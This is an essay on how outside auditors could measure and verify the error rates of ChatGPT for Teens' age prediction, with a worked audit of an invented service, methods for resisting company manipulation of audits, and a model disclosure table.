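On 18 August 2026, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky set out Common Sense Media's questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. They called for more transparency and outside testing, but didn't specify which figures would answer their questions.

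Ryan McBain, a researcher at RAND, was more specific nine days later in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026). He called the share of actual teens the system identifies "the figure that matters most". He wanted OpenAI to publish an evaluation plan with a timetable, disclose any differences between groups, and let independent researchers and regulators verify the results.

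Neither piece asked how many adults end up in teen mode, so OpenAI could satisfy both on paper by flagging nearly everyone.

Others have asked for similar things. Vaishnavi J (2025) asked in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* what accuracy is "good enough" when a system mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult. The experts in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* disagreed about the product but all wanted extensive independent testing.

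### Five levels of access

| Access | What an auditor could confirm | What the company could still hide or choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published totals | Whether the totals conflict with outside estimates | Which totals to publish, and who counts as a teenager |
| Company-run tests with a published protocol | Whether the method is sound | Tests and samples with worse results |
| Test accounts whose category the auditor can read | Whether the system keeps specific promises | Special treatment of accounts it recognizes |
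| A reference sample held by the auditor | Both error rates on a given date | Changes after the test |
| Supervised access to logs, thresholds and model versions | Whether the live system matches the tested one | Records it never made or doesn't show |

Companies already publish aggregate figures on teen users. On 7 October 2026, the day Common Sense Media released its assessment, OpenAI reported that less than 2 percent of teen users had spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. If "teen users" means accounts in teen mode, the figure leaves out every minor the system missed and includes adults it wrongly flagged. McBain makes a similar complaint about Instagram. Meta announced 54 million active teen accounts and said 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the protections on, but neither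 figure showed how many teenagers Instagram had missed.

Totals are more useful to someone who has an independent count to compare them with. Ofcom, the British regulator, examined four social media services that infer age from behavior, much as ChatGPT does, for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). It asked how many users got each service's child protections and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates.

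If a million children use a service and it protects 700,000 users, it has missed at least 30 percent of the children. If it protected a million users, half of them could still be adults, so a matching total would prove little. A shortfall isn't conclusive either, because Ofcom's estimates included logged-out users, while the services generally counted only accounts.

A good protocol for company-run tests would specify who was in the sample, how the testers knew participants' ages and which threshold they used. OpenAI's under-18 evaluations fall short of this standard because, as McBain points out, the company released the scores without the prompts, the number of cases or the detailed grading instructions.

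Even with a complete protocol, a company can repeat a test until it likes the result. If the true false-negative rate is 12 percent and a company tests ten samples of 100 minors, the lowest rate among the samples will typically be about 7 percent. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a similar problem with choosing among models. Auditors with the code and training data can catch a developer who edits a model's parameters by hand. But if the developer trains many models and submits the one with the best results, auditors may not notice even if they retrain that model. Companies should therefore register the protocol before the test and report every test they run.

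Outsiders can already check ChatGPT's age prediction with test accounts, because the settings show each account's age category. Outside testing can also prompt a company to disclose more. After the Youth AI Safety Institute tested parental alerts, OpenAI updated a help article to mention the three-hour wait for alerts.

The results can be hard to interpret without the company's help. KJR Labs, an Australian testing firm, opened 50 social media accounts with a stated age of 16, the minimum under Australia's social media law. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line* reports that only the livestreaming platform Kick refused to create an account without proof of age. The other platforms didn't ask for proof on any of the accounts. Meta objected that the regulator's guidance calls for formal checks when a user's behavior or a report suggests that they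 are underage. The objection is reasonable unless the testers made the accounts behave like those of younger children, which the article doesn't mention. If the platforms had shown KJR each account's predicted age, the testers could have told whether the software had examined the accounts.

However, a company that knows which accounts belong to testers can treat them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads it found. The regulators' searches then gave a false impression of how well Meta was filtering scams. Auditors of age prediction should therefore include some accounts that the company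 doesn't know about.

Supervised access would let auditors learn things they can't learn from test accounts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor see only a system's outputs. White-box access adds its inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access adds documents, code, data and internal test results. An auditor of age prediction would mostly need the documents and test results. Outsiders can't tell whether an account is in teen mode because the model flagged it or because the user stated an age under 18. An auditor could learn this from logs, along with how long each minor had spent in the adult service first.

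*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, partly because its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. The Ad Library case shows that this guarantee fails when a company can recognize the audit.

Auditors can't rely on logs alone, because the company supplies them. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies delayed promised data, shared data with errors that undermined published research, or changed an algorithm during a study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An auditor who holds the reference sample depends less on the company, because the company can't change the participants'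 ages.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor is testing an invented service called Example Chat. The auditor first publishes a protocol that defines the error rates, the accounts they cover, the sample sizes and how it will handle people who drop out. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the measures themselves and that companies get a chance to correct factual errors.

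The protocol's definitions need to be hard to exploit. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), a paper about recommender systems, argues that auditors should treat their measures as "security objects" and expect companies to look for loopholes. If the protocol counted a minor as detected if their account had ever been in teen mode, Example Chat could put everyone in teen mode for a day and report no misses. The protocol therefore uses each account's category on a particular date.

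Next, the auditor recruits 4,000 consenting users whose accounts are at least three months old and checks their ages using documents. The sample consists of 3,000 adults and 1,000 minors who gave an adult's date of birth, with 200 minors at each age from 13 to 17.

The auditor then gives the company a list of the accounts without the ages. For each account, the company returns the category, score and model version from a date before it received the list. If the company could reclassify the accounts after receiving the list, it could have employees read the participants' chats or use a slower, more accurate model than usual. Lowering the threshold for these accounts would be less useful to the company because, without knowing the ages, it could catch more minors only by flagging more adults.

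To check the company's answers, the auditor asks 300 randomly chosen participants to send a screenshot of their age category on that date. Suppose that the company changes 40 of the 4,000 records. If it guessed correctly every time, that would cut the number of missed minors from 220 to 180. The chance that at least one screenshot contradicts the company's records is:

1 − (1 − 40 ÷ 4,000)^300 = 95 percent

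Godinot and colleagues use this formula for "canaries", test cases whose answers the auditor already knows. It assumes that the company can't tell which participants sent screenshots.

Finally, the auditor matches the ages to the categories. It finds 220 of the 1,000 minors in the adult service and 140 of the 3,000 adults in teen mode, so the false-negative rate is 22 percent and the false-positive rate is 4.7 percent. With the scores, it can also calculate both rates at other thresholds, which it couldn't do from screenshots alone.

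The auditor repeats the test after model changes, and sometimes without warning. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that shows auditors one model and switches to another afterwards. Checking the same accounts again might not expose the switch, because the company could keep giving the same answers for those accounts and change the rest. Each new round therefore needs some new participants.

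### Hiding the sample from the company

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop a company from learning which cases an auditor is checking. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company labels all of them. It then gives the auditor a digest of the labels, a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose later changes. The auditor looks up a random sample of the labels using private information retrieval, a technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones.

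The method was developed for fairness audits, which a company can sometimes pass by changing only a few answers. In a test of 400 people in two equal groups, a company could hide a difference of one percentage point between the groups by changing two answers. With five canaries, each with an 80 percent chance of going unrecognized, the auditor would catch the company about 2 percent of the time. If the 400 were hidden among 2,000 people, a company that wanted a 95 percent chance of passing would change 220 answers, according to the paper's formulas, and would have a 37 percent chance of getting caught. But the company may not need that many changes, so hiding the 400 probably improves the auditor's chances by less than these figures suggest.

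In the paper's simulations with real datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small when one group made up only 8 percent of cases. Age prediction could have the same problem, because minors are a minority of accounts. The volunteers in the Example Chat audit also aren't a random sample of all accounts, so the paper's mathematical guarantee wouldn't strictly apply.

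The method still looks practical for a service as large as ChatGPT. A yes-or-no category takes one bit, so the categories of a billion accounts would fit in about 120 mebibytes. In the paper's tests, a lookup in a 128-mebibyte database took 28 milliseconds, so 4,000 lookups would take about two minutes, not counting preparation. The company also wouldn't learn which participants were minors, so it couldn't move the ones it had missed into teen mode unless the auditor identified them afterwards.

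An auditor can also check whether the answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explains that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions at once, and that the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. If the company's records showed equal miss rates for 13- and 17-year-olds, for example, the auditor should be suspicious.

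### Would error rates help minors avoid detection?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that overly broad access can help bad actors exploit a system's weaknesses. This is a good reason to keep signal weights private. A 15-year-old who learned that questions about algebra homework made the system more likely to classify them as a minor could take those questions to another chatbot. But a teenager who learns that the system misses 22 percent of minors doesn't learn how to evade it. OpenAI has also already named its main signals.

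Companies need to consider whether a breakdown of the error rate would help teenagers evade age prediction. Publishing a higher miss rate for 17-year-olds wouldn't help a 14-year-old, who can't change their age, but publishing a high miss rate for new accounts could, because anyone can open another account. Companies should still publish detection times, because OpenAI has already said that a prediction can take two weeks, and parents need to know about the delay more than teenagers do.

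An auditor who finds a specific trick for fooling an age check, however, should tell the company and the regulator before telling the public. In one case McBain describes, a boy drew wrinkles and stubble on his face with a marker, and Roblox's face scan then put him in the 21-plus category.

### Can auditors protect children's data?

The services that infer age from behavior told Ofcom they had considered privacy in choosing this approach. An audit could undo some of the privacy benefit, because someone would have to collect children's identity documents and connect them to accounts that may contain conversations about self-harm or sex. A leak could seriously harm the children who took part.

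The audit described above limits this risk because the auditor, who knows the participants' ages, never sees their chats. The company has the chats but doesn't receive the ages. Vaishnavi J argues that treating safety and privacy as opposites can hide options that serve both, and this audit is a fairly good example of such an option.

Publishing detailed results, unlike a single error rate, might reveal how the company classified a particular child. If only three deaf 13-year-olds took part and the company misclassified all three, anyone who knew that one of them had participated would learn that the company had misclassified that child. Auditors should therefore withhold results for very small groups and keep individual records on secure computers.

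### Old figures and unfair comparisons

OpenAI keeps refining its model, so a published error rate may soon be wrong. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. A company could reasonably fear that journalists would keep quoting a bad result long after it had fixed the problem.

Secrecy hasn't stopped OpenAI's leaked 12 percent figure from circulating without a model version or a reliable date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings include the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. A company that disliked an expired figure could replace it with a new one.

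Comparisons between companies are harder to make fair. Ofcom reports that on average 57.8 percent of the people who completed an age check were judged to be adults, but that this share varied a lot between types of service. It warns that the variation may partly reflect who uses them. Error rates have the same problem, as two invented services show:

| Age | Service A: minors missed | Service B: minors missed | Service B: share of its minors |
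| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 8% | 12% | 35% |
| 14 | 12% | 17% | 30% |
| 15 | 18% | 24% | 20% |
| 16 | 27% | 34% | 10% |
| 17 | 45% | 53% | 5% |

Service A has equal numbers of minors at each age, so it misses 22 percent of them overall. Service B is worse at every age but misses only 20 percent, because its minors are younger. With Service A's mix of ages, Service B would miss 28 percent. Companies can solve this part of the problem by publishing the rate for each age and an overall rate for a standard mix of ages.

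Some differences would remain because Character.AI's users leave different evidence than ChatGPT's users do. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade group, wants governments to measure accuracy and require minimum levels, according to Biometric Update. Its members would probably benefit if platforms had to buy better age checks, but the proposal is sensible as long as the law also specifies the age mix.

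### Lawsuits and trade secrets

If a company publishes a false-negative rate of 22 percent, lawyers for injured children will quote it. A competitor that had never measured its errors would have no such figure for lawyers to find, so voluntary disclosure could penalize the more careful company. Settlements can be large. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to the Los Angeles Times.

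That is a strong argument against relying on companies to volunteer their error rates, but not against requiring every company to measure and publish them. An overall rate also doesn't show that a company knew a particular user was a child. Legislators could state this in the law while still letting courts consider what the company did after it learned the rate. Keeping the rate secret may not protect a company anyway, because plaintiffs in the US can often obtain its internal documents.

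Trade secrecy is a better argument for withholding some information. Brundage and colleagues want much more auditing, but they accept that many details are legitimately confidential. A competitor with OpenAI's code and signal weights could copy work that took years, but it couldn't build a model from an error rate. NIST already publishes error rates for named developers' face software without learning how the software works.

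While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right, its argument supports letting auditors test age prediction with a reference sample, which doesn't require the code.

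When auditors do need secret material, Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections. A company could let auditors analyze a model through an interface that prevents copying, or have them work in a secure room. It could also bind them to confidentiality by contract.

### What should only regulators see?

The risk of evasion, children's privacy and trade secrecy justify reporting some details confidentially, such as signal weights, individual records, code, and ways to fool the system that haven't been fixed. Better labels would address concerns about old figures and unfair comparisons, and clearer law would address the fear of lawsuits. None of these objections is a good reason to give the error rates only to a regulator.

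Ofcom's report shows how confidentiality limits what the public can learn. Parents can read that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of child users, but Ofcom removed the services' names, citing confidentiality. The report also lists the measures that services said they considered, including false-positive and false-negative rates, but doesn't give the results.

Confidential reporting gave Ofcom enough information to question the services individually, but a regulator can't collect figures that companies don't have. Only six of the 32 services gave Ofcom data on how many appeals had succeeded. Ofcom now says services should replace or supplement age inference unless they can show with reliable evidence that it is highly effective, which gives them a reason to start measuring how well it works.

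### A model disclosure

The table uses invented numbers to show what Example Chat could disclose after its audit. It lists who paid the auditor because Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and rules to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. It also gives the number of tests, so readers can tell whether the company might have picked the best result.

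| Field | Illustrative entry | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts covered | Logged-in US accounts at least three months old, with an adult's stated age | Public |
| Date and model version | 1 March 2027, version 7 | Public |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027, or earlier if the model or threshold changes | Public |
| Auditor | Outside firm, paid by Example Chat; the company didn't see participants' ages | Public |
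| Reference sample | 1,000 minors and 3,000 adults, with ages checked from documents | Public |
| Share of invited people who took part | 20% of minors, 45% of adults | Public |
| Tests run on this version | 2, including this one | Public |
| Minors treated as adults | 22% (95% interval: 20–25%) | Public |
| The same, by age | 13: 8%; 14: 12%; 15: 18%; 16: 27%; 17: 45% | Public |
| Minors still treated as adults after sign-up | 1 day: 97%; 1 week: 74%; 2 weeks: 48%; 1 month: 31% | Public |
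| Adults treated as minors | 4.7% (95% interval: 4.0–5.5%) | Public |
| The same, by age | 18–25: 10%; over 25: 2% | Public |
| Both rates after appeals | 23% of minors, 2% of adults | Public |
| Rates at a lower threshold | 15% of minors missed, 9% of adults flagged | Public |
| Rates at a higher threshold | 31% of minors missed, 2% of adults flagged | Public |
| Share of covered accounts flagged | 6.9% | Public |
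| Estimated share belonging to minors | 3% | Public |
| Flagged accounts that belong to minors | 34% | Public |
| Rates by language, sex and disability | Spanish speakers: 27% of minors missed, 8% of adults flagged | Public for large groups; vetted researchers and regulators for small ones |
| Individual records without names | Age, score, category and account age for 4,000 people | Vetted researchers and regulators, on secure computers |
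| Full results of every test | 2 reports | Vetted researchers and regulators |
| Threshold and signal weights | Threshold of 0.62; weights for 40 signals | Regulators |
| Known ways to avoid detection | 4 found, 3 fixed | Regulators |
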